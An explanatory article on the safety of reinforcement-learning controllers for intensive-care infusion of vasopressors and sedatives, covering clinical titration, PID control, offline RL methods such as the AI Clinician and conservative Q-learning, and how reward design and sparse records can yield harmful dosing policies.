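# Safety and assurance of reinforcement-learning controllers for intensive-care drug infusion

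## What does an infusion controller in intensive care do?

An infusion controller sets how fast a pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. Intensive care units treat people whose organs are failing or who need a machine to breathe. Two groups of drugs used there need almost constant adjustment: sedatives, which keep a patient calm enough to tolerate a breathing tube, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Staff can't work out the right rate in advance because patients differ in how strongly they respond, and each patient's response changes from hour to hour. They therefore titrate the drug, which means they change the rate, watch what happens, and change it again.

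Engineers began automating parts of this job in the 1970s with systems for treating dangerously high blood pressure, according to *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026). Newer work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns how to act by maximising a number, called the reward, over time. Here the software learns mostly from old hospital records. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what staff know about a patient to a dose. The hard question is how to tell whether such a policy is safe before it doses a patient, and much of the answer depends on how these drugs harm people and who has final control over the pump.

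### Vasopressors

The usual target is mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). If MAP falls too far, organs stop getting enough blood. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, note that even brief episodes of low pressure are associated with kidney injury, heart injury and higher mortality. Sicker patients tend to have lower pressures anyway, so this association doesn't measure how much harm a particular ten-minute dip causes.

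The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) set the standard treatment targets for septic shock, the collapse in blood pressure that a severe infection can cause. They recommend an initial mean arterial pressure (MAP) target of 65 mmHg over higher ones, allow a band of about 5 mmHg because nobody can hold a pressure exactly, and suggest 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 and over. Norepinephrine is the first-choice drug. If its dose keeps rising, doctors should consider adding vasopressin, which acts on different receptors.

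Norepinephrine tightens arteries and veins and makes the heart contract a little harder. According to *Pharmacologic Strategies for Intraoperative Hypotension When Ephedrine Is Unavailable*, the extra resistance may reduce the volume of blood that a weak heart pumps with each beat, so the blood pressure reading can improve while blood flow gets worse. DrugCentral, which reprints the US label, lists tissue ischaemia (damage from lack of blood supply), abnormal heart rhythms, and tissue death where the drug leaks out of the vein as risks.

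Setting a high blood pressure target can also harm patients. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* describes a large randomised trial in septic shock that compared targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mmHg. Mortality did not differ, but 7% of the high-target group developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, against 3% of the low-target group. A controller scored only on how high it raises blood pressure would therefore steer patients toward the range with more atrial fibrillation.

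Staff measure MAP either with an inflating cuff, which gives readings at intervals, or with a catheter in an artery, which gives one with every heartbeat. SCCM advises the catheter for patients who need moderate to high, rising or multiple vasopressor doses. Pressure doesn't show whether tissue is getting enough blood, so staff also track lactate and capillary refill time. Lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, and for some other reasons. Capillary refill time is how long a fingertip takes to regain its colour after being pressed. Measuring lactate requires a blood sample, so a controller attached to an arterial catheter may get thousands of pressure readings for every lactate result.

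### Sedatives and opioids

Too little sedation leaves a patient frightened or pulling at the breathing tube. Too little pain relief is harder to spot. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) cites indications that staff miss or undertreat pain in nearly 70% of patients. The harms of oversedation take longer to appear. *The A2B Trial* (2026), a summary for emergency physicians, links heavy sedation with propofol or benzodiazepines to delirium and more time on the ventilator. About 62% of patients in the trial it covers were deeply sedated when they entered.

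Propofol, the most widely used sedative, also acts on the heart and lungs. The US prescribing label, FDA's *DIPRIVAN (propofol injectable emulsion)*, lists slow heart rate, low blood pressure and pauses in breathing among the common reactions. It also warns of cardiac arrest and of propofol infusion syndrome, a rare and often fatal failure of metabolism and circulation. *Diprivan PI*, an archived 2007 label, reports that arterial pressure sometimes falls by more than 30% during induction of anaesthesia. Propofol also accumulates, and a label reprinted by NDClist warns that blood concentrations can become excessive if staff don't lower the rate during a long infusion.

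The two infusions therefore interact. More propofol can lower the MAP, and a nurse or controller responding only to the MAP may give norepinephrine when reducing the propofol would have been enough.

Dexmedetomidine leaves patients easier to rouse but slows the heart. A 2018 guideline, since updated, preferred either propofol or dexmedetomidine to benzodiazepines such as midazolam (Guideline Central, 2025). Opioids such as fentanyl and morphine treat pain, but they also strengthen propofol's effects on breathing and circulation.

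The choice of sedative is less settled than the guidelines might suggest. Lewis, Balas and Stollings (2025), in *A Focused Update to the Clinical Practice Guideline*, suggest dexmedetomidine over propofol where light sedation or less delirium matters most. AACN's *Key Takeaways From the 2025 Focused Update to the PADIS Guidelines* explains that this accepts a higher risk of a slow heart in exchange for less delirium and more time at the target level. Three months after the update, Walsh, Parker and colleagues, in *Dexmedetomidine- or Clonidine-Based Sedation Compared With Propofol in Critically Ill Patients*, reported on 1,404 patients in 41 British units. Dexmedetomidine did not get patients off the ventilator significantly sooner than propofol. Agitation occurred about 1.5 times as often with dexmedetomidine, and severe slowing of the heart about 1.6 times as often. Anyone who writes a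 reward for a sedation policy has to decide how to weigh these outcomes against each other.

Nurses in that trial scored sedation every four hours on the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), which runs from −5 (unresponsive) to +4 (combative), with a usual target of −2 to +1. The bispectral index (BIS) is a continuous alternative computed from brain waves. It runs from 0 to 100, with lower numbers for deeper sedation. *Propofol*, a 2025 review of the drug in children's anaesthesia, matches a BIS of 40–60 to a concentration of 1.8–3.5 mg per litre. That BIS range suits surgery, but is too low for a patient who should open their eyes to a voice.

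### How a nurse adjusts the rate

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, requires in *Medication Administration* that a titration order name the drug and its route, a starting rate, the size and frequency of changes, and a maximum. Staff also need a measurable goal, which may be in a separate order. Augusta University's *Adult Critical Care Intravenous Infusions Titration Protocol* (2015, revised 2022) is an example from one hospital.

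| Drug | Start | Step | Interval | Maximum | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine | 0.1 µg/kg/min | 0.02 | 2 min | 3 | MAP |
| Propofol | 5 µg/kg/min | 5 | 30 min | 80 | RASS |
| Dexmedetomidine | 0.2 µg/kg/h | 0.1 | 30 min | 1.5 | RASS |
| Midazolam | 1 mg/h | 0.5 | 30 min | 20 | RASS |
| Fentanyl | 0.5 µg/kg/h | 0.5 | 60 min | 10 | RASS |

A patient on norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min might have a MAP of 58 against a target of 65. The nurse raises the rate to 0.12, waits two minutes, and raises it to 0.14 if MAP hasn't changed. If the nurse keeps raising the rate every two minutes, it reaches 0.20 eight minutes after the first change. But Felippe and colleagues put the delay between a change in norepinephrine infusion and its effect on pressure at three to five minutes, so each increase comes before the previous one has taken effect. The table does not account for this delay,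 though an experienced nurse does. For sudden, life-threatening swings, the protocol leaves the size and timing of changes to the nurse, who must notify the provider immediately. The nurse must also notify the provider whenever the rate exceeds 1 µg/kg/min.

The Augusta nurses do not titrate vasopressin in septic shock. They run it at a fixed 1.8 units an hour, though a physician may authorise 2.4 if the MAP is still off target after four hours. By contrast, *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality* reports that clinicians in the OPTPRESS trial could titrate it up to 0.04 units a minute (2.4 an hour) once a patient needed norepinephrine at 0.1 µg/kg/min. The records reflect these local practices, so a hospital that never titrates vasopressin produces almost no data on what titrating it would do.

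Manual control is also imprecise. Felippe and colleagues cite observations that norepinephrine infusions are outside their target range for about half of treatment time, and that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure. Stricter written orders may not fix this. AONL's *Study* reports that researchers who surveyed nurses concluded that the Joint Commission's 2017 titration rules created moral dilemmas and safety concerns, though the survey did not count injuries.

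### Controllers that learn nothing

Most automatic vasopressor systems in surgery and critical care use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. With *e* for the error, meaning the target minus the measured pressure, one common form is:

rate = Kp × (e + Ki × accumulated e + Kd × rate of change of e)

The proportional term responds to the present gap. The integral term adds up past gaps, so a small shortfall that persists eventually raises the dose. The derivative term responds to the trend. Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers, called gains, that an engineer tunes.

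In *Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure*, Sasaki, Kawada and colleagues (2024) report controller gains of Kp = 0.004 µg/kg/min per mmHg, Ki = 0.006 per second and Kd = 96 seconds. They tuned these on anaesthetised dogs, so the example here illustrates the arithmetic and is not a guide to dosing people. Suppose the patient's mean arterial pressure had been steady at 65 mmHg on 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, with the integral term maintaining that rate, and the pressure has just settled at 58 mmHg.

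- The error is 7 mmHg, and the proportional term adds 0.004 × 7 = 0.028 at once, for a rate of 0.128.
- For as long as the gap stays at 7, the integral term adds 0.004 × 0.006 × 7 every second. That makes about 0.010 a minute, so the rate after one minute is about 0.138.
- The derivative term adds nothing, because the pressure is steady. Were it still falling by 1 mmHg every 30 seconds, the term would add another 0.013.

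The actual device is more aggressive because its designers wanted it to correct low pressure faster than high pressure. It inflates shortfalls before the calculation, so a gap of 7 counts as roughly 17, and the immediate jump is nearer 0.07 than 0.028. It recalculates every two seconds, never exceeds 1 µg/kg/min, and stops the drug if the MAP goes more than 10 mmHg over target. In six beagles, the median share of time within 5 mmHg of the target was 96% over the second 15 minutes. The same gains worked well enough in five of the dogs, but the sixth was within that range only 63% of the time, and its pressure was too low for most of the rest.

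PID controllers are prone to windup. If the pump is at its maximum rate or the pressure signal drops out, the error keeps accumulating, and the accumulated total keeps drug flowing after the pressure has recovered. In *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026) let the total decay whenever the pressure was within 5 mmHg of target and capped how fast the infusion rate could change. They also tuned each controller twice, to reach the target in 4–6 minutes or in 7–10. Faster correction shortens the time at low pressure but raises the risk of overshoot, and no choice of gains removes this tradeoff.

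Target-controlled infusion, a common way to give propofol in operating theatres, works without measuring the patient. The anaesthetist enters a desired drug concentration, and the pump derives the rate from a pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations for how the body distributes and clears a drug. *A study protocol for a feasibility study* describes the usual three compartments: the blood, well-supplied tissue such as the brain, and poorly supplied tissue such as fat. In *High initial target blood concentration in target‐controlled infusion*, the pump responds to a target of 3.0 µg/ml with a rapid first dose, then keeps changing the rate. The calculated blood concentration reaches the target in about 15 seconds and the calculated brain concentration in about 15 minutes. *Development of extended pharmacokinetic models for propofol* notes that no real-time measurement of propofol concentration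 exists for routine use, so if a patient clears the drug unusually slowly, the display will still show 3.0 when the real concentration is higher. The pump changes its own rate, but only a person closes the feedback loop, by looking at the patient and resetting the target.

### The same infusion as a reinforcement-learning problem

A PID controller adjusts the infusion rate to reduce the difference between a measured value and a target someone has set. Its equation has no term for whether the patient survives. Reinforcement learning can include survival in the objective, which is a large part of its appeal here.

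Suppose the norepinephrine patient's controller makes one decision an hour. The *state* is the patient's current condition, including the MAP of 58, the current infusion rate, and anything else relevant to what happens next. The *action* is the rate for the coming hour. The *reward* is a number for each hour. A designer might give 1 point when the MAP stays between 60 and 70 and subtract a large penalty for death. The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action for each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

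That total is the return. Romero-Hernández and Camara write it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current hour, r₁ for the next, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. They use 0.99 with hourly steps. A penalty 24 hours ahead then keeps 79% of its weight; at 0.9 it would keep 8%, and the software would barely register tomorrow.

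The *action value* is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a large increase in norepinephrine brings the MAP into the band for two hours and overshoots in the third, for a value of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A small increase misses the band in the first hour and hits it in the next two, for a lower value of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the reward also includes a 10-point penalty for a dangerous heart rhythm, and the large increase makes one 5 percentage points more likely in the third hour, its value falls by 0.81 × 0.05 × 10, or about 0.4, to roughly 1.5. The small increase then has the higher value, because someone chose to include heart rhythms in the reward, even though the patient is the same.

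Monitors don't show a patient's whole state, a problem called *partial observability*. Two patients can both have a MAP of 58, one because infection has relaxed the blood vessels and the other because of undetected bleeding, and norepinephrine suits the first far better. The usual remedy is to give the policy the history of measurements and doses instead of only the latest values. Romero-Hernández and Camara do this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from hour to hour. The history can help only if the hidden problem has affected the measurements.

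In textbook reinforcement learning, the software explores by trying actions, including bad ones, and learns from the results. In a game, a bad action means at worst starting again. In intensive care, exploration would mean giving one patient too little norepinephrine and another too much to see what happens, which would likely cause kidney injury in the first and ischaemia in the second. Randomised trials also experiment on patients, but doctors can defend each treatment before the trial starts, which they cannot do for doses chosen by random exploration.

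Researchers have therefore turned to *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded decisions without trying new actions on patients. However, the records show only what followed the doses clinicians gave, so the software has to extrapolate the effects of any other dose.

### Who changes the rate

Felippe and colleagues argue against treating automation as a switch between manual and autonomous, and describe a graded scale. Five degrees are worth separating.

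| Degree | What happens at a MAP of 58 mmHg |
|---|---|
| Silent | The software computes a rate and stores it out of the treating staff's sight. |
| Advisory | The software displays a rate, which a clinician accepts, changes or ignores. |
| Confirm before change | The software prepares the new rate, and the pump waits for a clinician's approval. |
| Closed loop within limits | The device changes the rate itself, inside bounds that people set beforehand. |
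| Full closed loop | The device changes the rate with no such bounds and no standing supervision. |

The beagle controller is a closed loop within limits because it has a ceiling and a cut-off. The last row is mostly theoretical, since Felippe and colleagues consider human supervision essential on every current platform. They add that requiring confirmation reduces some of the risk of automation but can bring back the delay and workload that automation was meant to remove.

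Results from one row of the table are weak evidence about another. An advisory system's good record may be partly due to doctors ignoring its bad recommendations. No doctor screens each dose from a closed-loop controller, which also depends on a pressure signal and a pump connection that an advisory system may not use. Conversely, holding the MAP steady for two hours doesn't show that a device's doses improve survival.

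Most published work on learned dosing aims to advise clinicians and relies on past patient records, including the best-known example, the AI Clinician for sepsis. The earlier sedation studies that Romero-Hernández and Camara review all trained on stored records, the largest on 6,843 intensive-care stays. Researchers in this field usually test their systems on other records held back from training. The devices that have controlled vasopressor infusions themselves use older engineering methods. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found six randomised trials of such devices, with 215 participants in total, and all tested controllers built on fuzzy logic, PID or other hand-designed rules.

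The records come largely from two American collections. MIMIC holds de-identified data from one Boston hospital, and Romero-Hernández and Camara drew 47,144 stays from its fourth version, MIMIC-IV. The eICU database covers more than 200,000 stays at about 200 hospitals, so it is often used to check whether a policy learned from MIMIC works at other hospitals. Researchers often compare how ill the patients were using the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse failure.

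## How is a dosing policy learned from hospital records?

Researchers turn old hospital records into a dosing policy in seven steps. They select patients, divide each stay into time intervals, summarise the patient's condition at each interval, group the doses into a list of possible actions, choose a reward, estimate the value of every action, and set the policy to choose the action with the highest estimate. People make the decisions in the first five steps, and software carries out the last two. The policy can't learn about anything people left out in those first five steps.

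The standard example is the AI Clinician, which recommends intravenous fluids and vasopressors for adults with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

### Patients, time steps and states

Komorowski and colleagues built the system on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, and held back a fifth of them to choose between models. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in eRI, a Philips research database. Every patient had a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. The team dropped another 331 eRI units because their drug records were too sparse.

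They also removed patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer choosing doses to keep the patient alive. They assumed treatment had been withdrawn if a patient had received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the data window, and died within 24 hours. But patients taken off vasopressors too early can also meet these criteria, so the rule may remove some of the cases most important for learning a dosing policy.

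The team divided up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis into four-hour steps, and averaged or summed the measurements within each. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, concedes that four hours is "quite coarse" and describes it as a compromise with the available data. Norepinephrine, however, acts within minutes. If a patient's MAP falls to 45 mmHg for 20 minutes and stays at 72 for the rest of the step, the software receives an average of about 70. A policy built this way can suggest a general level of support, but it can't titrate the drug as a nurse does.

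Each step has 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and treatment so far. The team filled a missing value with the last recorded one for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps with values from similar patients. Laboratory results are timestamped when staff took the sample, so the software sometimes had a result before the doctors did.

A clustering algorithm then sorted all these steps into 750 groups of similar steps, called states. Two more states stand for death and discharge. The software treats all patients in the same state as identical. More states would separate patients better but leave fewer records in each, and the team wanted to stay below 1,000.

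### Doses and reward

The AI Clinician has 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The lowest level is a dose of zero, and the others are quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave. The boundaries between the vasopressor quartiles are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine equivalent. The team coded the highest vasopressor dose within each step, so ten minutes at 0.30 is coded the same as four hours at 0.30.

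The reward is +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no other rewards during the stay, and the discount factor is 0.99. The 2019 reply defends rewarding survival rather than blood pressure on the grounds that trials had found no difference in mortality between pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term numbers can worsen survival. The drawback is that each stay yields only one reward, which the software has to divide among about 14 decisions.

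### From counts to recommendations

For each state and action, the team counted how often patients moved to each other state. Dividing by the total gives T(s′|s,a), the estimated probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The action value is then

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward on arrival and V(s′) is the value of the new state. Suppose 20 patients in one state received a moderate vasopressor dose and little fluid. If 12 of them moved to a state worth 80 and eight to a state worth 30, the action is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30), or about 59.

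A state's value depends on the policy, so the software uses a method called policy iteration. It starts with a random policy, computes the value of every state under it, and switches each state to its highest-valued action. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

The team excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the policy close to known practice. The data are still thin. The training admissions contain roughly 200,000 four-hour decisions for 18,750 possible combinations of state and action, which would be about ten decisions per combination if clinicians had spread them evenly, but they did not. As evidence of safety, the 2019 reply cites the 513 of 750 states in which clinicians took the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the software recommended something clinicians did 5% of the time or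 less.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy from different clusterings and kept the one with the best worst-case estimate on the held-back patients. On eRI, they estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. These values are average returns on the scale from −100 to +100, not survival rates. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. It would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

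No patient received a dose because of this system, and critics soon challenged how the team had estimated its value. IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* (2018) reported that the first hospital tests would hide the recommendations from doctors. The article also raised the idea of an AI that runs the pumps itself. The study provides no evidence about that, because it doesn't cover a live pressure signal or decisions made more often than every four hours. The team wrote in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device.

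### Why Q-learning overvalues rare doses

Counting works when there are only 750 states. Many later systems feed the measurements straight into a neural network, which outputs a value for every dose, and fit those values by Q-learning. The basic update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The software takes one recorded step, in which a patient in state s received dose a, earned reward r and moved to state s′. It multiplies the value of the best dose available in s′ by the discount factor γ and adds r. It then moves its old estimate of the value of dose a in state s towards this total, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of the gap it covers. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next dose has a value of 3, the total is 3.7. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.17.

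The "max" can cause large errors when a dose has few records. Suppose the next state offers three doses, each truly worth 3. Clinicians gave two of them thousands of times, and the software estimates their values at 3.0 and 3.1. They gave the third only four times, all four patients happened to do well, and the estimate is 6. The maximum is therefore 6, which raises the total in the example from 3.7 to 6.4. The error then spreads to the estimates for every earlier state that leads to this one. The network also outputs a value for a dose with no records at all, and there are no data to check it against.

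Offline, the software never gets to try the overrated dose and see it fail, so the error stays and the final policy recommends it.

### Ways to restrain it

*Conservative Q-learning* lowers the values of doses that the records don't support. The method comes from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A common version adds this penalty to the training objective, with a weight w:

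w × [log Σ exp Q(s,a) − average Q of the recorded doses]

The first term is a smoothed maximum of the values of all doses, and the highest value dominates it. In the example, this term is about 6.1 and the recorded average is about 3.05, so the difference is about 3. If training lowers the rare dose's value to 3.0, the difference shrinks to about 1.1. The values of common doses change less because thousands of recorded outcomes constrain them.

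*Implicit Q-learning* avoids estimating the value of unrecorded doses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum with an expectile, an average that gives more weight to high values than to low ones. If half the recorded doses in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the ordinary average is 5. An expectile set at 0.8 gives values above it four times the weight of values below it, which makes it 8. Four lucky records among thousands barely change it. The software uses this number as the value of the next state. It then learns a policy by copying clinicians' doses, with extra weight on those that did better than the state's value. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that a single setting adjusts the policy between plain imitation and always choosing the highest-valued dose.

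*Behaviour regularisation* penalises the policy directly for departing from what clinicians did. One version maximises

(1 − ε) × expected return − ε × difference from the clinicians' doses

With ε at 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with ε at 1 it is imitation.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that the method's value estimate, averaged over the doses a policy would choose, doesn't exceed the policy's true value. The method can still overestimate the value of a single dose, particularly one that clinicians often gave. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the bound requires a suitable penalty weight, and developers can't find that weight by trying policies on patients.

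All of these methods treat a dose as safe if clinicians often gave it to patients who look alike in the data, so they also treat common clinical mistakes as safe. For example, if the data don't show which patients were bleeding, norepinephrine can look well supported for those patients, even though it suits them least.

### Sedation

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017), Prasad, Cheng and colleagues learned a policy meant to help clinicians decide when a patient is ready to come off the ventilator. The policy also chooses a sedation level, because the two decisions are closely linked. They used fitted Q-iteration, which turns Q-learning into a series of ordinary prediction problems. The software computes a target for every recorded step, fits a model to those targets, and uses the model to compute better targets. The survey *Deep Reinforcement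 Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) gives the details of the cohort and reward.

| Study | Cohort | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 8,860 admissions | Ventilator on or off, with four sedation levels | Stable vital signs and successful removal of the tube, minus penalties for reinsertion and ventilator time |
| Yu and colleagues | 8,860 admissions | Ventilator on or off, with four propofol levels | Stable vital signs and how well the patient does off the ventilator, minus ventilator time |
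| Eghbali and colleagues | 1,757 patients | Any hourly dose of propofol and fentanyl | Sedation and MAP in range, minus a penalty for drug dose |
| Eghbali and colleagues, follow-up | 1,346 patients | Raise, lower or keep propofol, midazolam and fentanyl | Sedation and MAP in range, and no delirium |

In *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Ren and Dong (2020) added the ε penalty above and used ten-minute steps. They judged the resulting policy by how often its choices matched the clinicians'. For ventilation, the policy matched more than 99% of the time, but its inputs included whether the patient was already on the ventilator, which rarely changes within ten minutes. For propofol, it matched 41.5% of the time, the same as the version without the penalty, though its doses were closer to the clinicians' when they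 differed. Agreement is an odd test because a policy that copied the clinicians perfectly would score 100% without improving care.

In *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021) let the software choose any amount of propofol and fentanyl instead of limiting it to fixed dose levels. They measured sedation on the Riker scale, which runs from 1 (unarousable) to 7 (dangerously agitated), with a target of 3 to 4. The reward also favoured a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 65 to 85 mmHg.

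The blood-pressure part of that reward is close to +1 inside the range and close to −1 outside it, so a MAP of 58 scores almost the same as a MAP of 35. The formula also gives a reward only when the patient has moved closer to the targets since the hour before. Taken literally, it gives no reward for a patient who stays inside both ranges all day. The team chose a discount factor of 0.001 because it worked best on their validation data. This gives the next hour's reward a thousandth of the weight of the present hour's, so in effect the policy plans one hour ahead. All 1,757 patients survived, so the data also contained no deaths to learn from.

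In the reported results, mean arterial pressure (MAP) was in range 82% of the time under the learned policy and 55% under the clinicians. Sedation was in range 91% of the time under the policy and 83% under the clinicians. The clinicians' figures come from real patients, but the policy's come from a neural network's predictions of how patients would have responded. The predicted sedation scores vary implausibly little, with a standard deviation of 0.07, against 1.04 for real patients. A network that predicts something near the average response will show almost any patient in range, so the comparison is weak evidence that the policy's doses are better.

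The follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Sedation and Delirium Management*, added midazolam and included delirium in the reward. It reports that patients had delirium 73% of the time under clinicians and 4% under the learned policy. An effect that large should first raise doubts about the method. Romero-Hernández and Camara have since compared rewards based on pain and on mortality, which none of these four studies did.

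### Two vasopressors at once

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, asked how the list of actions shapes the policy. Their software decides whether to give vasopressin and how much norepinephrine to give alongside it, for patients with septic shock who are already on norepinephrine. They compared three ways to code the norepinephrine dose:

- **Continuous:** any rate up to 0.5 µg/kg/min.
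- **Discrete:** the same range cut into 3, 5 or 10 blocks.
- **Directional:** a change from the current rate in steps of 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.1 or 0.2 either way.

The directional version is closest to how a nurse titrates. In every version, the team recorded any rate above 0.5 as 0.5, so a patient on 1.5 looks the same as a patient on 0.5. They also kept the norepinephrine dose above zero, so the policy can never recommend stopping the drug.

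The choice of coding had a large effect. Clinicians gave vasopressin 38.8% of the time. The learned policies recommended it anywhere from 12% to 97% of the time, from the same records and the same reward. Changing the weight of the conservative penalty also moved the figure a long way, as these results for the directional version show:

| Penalty weight | Vasopressin, maximum step 0.1 | Vasopressin, maximum step 0.2 |
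|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6% | 97.3% |
| 0.0001 | 12.4% | 31.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| 0.01 | 45.9% | 38.7% |

The share wouldn't vary this erratically if the records were enough to determine when vasopressin helps. Increasing the penalty doesn't bring it steadily closer to clinical practice either. Zou and colleagues list a single random seed, so some of the variation may be noise between training runs, which would not be much more reassuring.

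They also report a "more than 3×" improvement in expected reward, which compares two models' gains over clinicians. For this experiment they used a fuller reward from OVISS, a study of when to start vasopressin. Clinicians averaged 112 points per stay. The continuous model gained an estimated 7 points over them, and the best model, which divides the dose into ten blocks and has a memory of earlier steps, gained 43. The best model's expected reward is thus about 39% higher than the clinicians', while the continuous model's gain could be zero, since its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 14.2. The team switched off the conservative penalty for this comparison, so the largest claimed benefit comes from a policy without it. They reported no result for directional dosing.

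### Language models

Two dosing policies for sepsis from late 2026 add a language model. Both keep the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate clinicians. It reads labelled measurements and assigns a probability to each of the 25 actions. The system samples eight suggestions from those probabilities. A separate numerical model, trained in the style of implicit Q-learning, sets aside the suggestions on which its two internal estimates disagree most and picks the highest-valued of the rest. If all eight fail that check, it picks from all of them, so the check is only a preference and does not enforce a safety limit.

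The team tested this on the records of 500 patients from MIMIC-III. On a scale from −1 to +1, they estimated its value at 0.21 above the clinicians', with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.30. They also tested it on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, where they refitted the numerical parts and considered only vasopressors. The estimated gain there was 0.06, and the interval included zero. The language model contributed little to the gain. An ordinary numerical imitator had the same estimated value before selection, and selection improved both. Without training on clinicians' decisions, the language model scored below the clinicians.

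The system also writes an explanation, but only after it has fixed the dose, so a persuasive text can't change the treatment. For the same reason, the text describes the patient's measurements and can't show a doctor why the software chose that dose.

*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the dose with a decision transformer, a network that learns to predict the clinician's next action from the history so far and a target for how much the patient should improve. It uses a language model only to encode short descriptions of the patient, such as how severe the illness is and how the last treatment went.

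Wu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated patients. A forecasting model predicts how each patient responds to a dose, the policy chooses the next dose from that prediction, and this repeats for five or ten steps. The score is the predicted fall in SAPS-II, a measure of illness severity. On MIMIC-III, the system scored 8.75 after ten steps, and the best rival scored 2.94. However, the scores aren't directly comparable because each method had its own forecasting model, which the team kept training while refining the policy. The improvement target also came from what later happened to the real patient, which clinicians at the bedside would not yet know.

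## How can a learned policy come out dangerous?

Training software can work correctly and still produce a harmful policy. The reward may leave out an outcome that matters, the records may not show why staff changed a dose, or researchers may mix up the order of events when they divide a patient's stay into time steps. The policy's score may not reveal any of these faults, because researchers usually compute it from the same reward and prepared records.

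### A reward that leaves out survival

To see what happens when a reward ignores survival, Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies on the same 47,144 stays. Both choose hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The pain-only policy tries to minimise reported pain. The joint policy tries to minimise both pain and death, counting any death up to 30 days after discharge. For each hour of a stay that lasts T hours, the reward is

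r = −w₁ × (1/T) × (pain score ÷ highest possible score) − w₂ × D

where D is 1 in the last hour if the patient died and 0 at all other times. Setting w₂ to 0 gives the pain-only policy. For the joint policy, w₂ is ten times w₁.

Suppose w₁ is 1 and two patients each stay 100 hours. One has a pain score of 5 out of 10 throughout and survives, while the other has a score of 3 throughout and dies. Their totals under the pain-only reward are −0.5 and −0.3, so training on that reward favors the second stay. Under the joint reward, the totals are −0.5 and −10.3.

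Including death in the joint reward still doesn't guarantee that survival comes first, because pain relief can offset a higher risk of death. Cutting pain from 5 to 3 adds 0.2 to the reward, which cancels out a 2-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. The discount factor of 0.99 an hour reduces the weight of death further, because the penalty for it comes last. Judged from the first hour of a 100-hour stay, the same pain relief would offset a rise of about 3.4 points. From the first hour of a 500-hour stay, it would offset about 60. The trained policy is unlikely to make trades that extreme, since a separate term keeps its doses close to the clinicians'.

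Neither reward includes blood pressure, breathing or delirium. Both also depend on reported pain, so a patient too deeply sedated to respond may appear comfortable.

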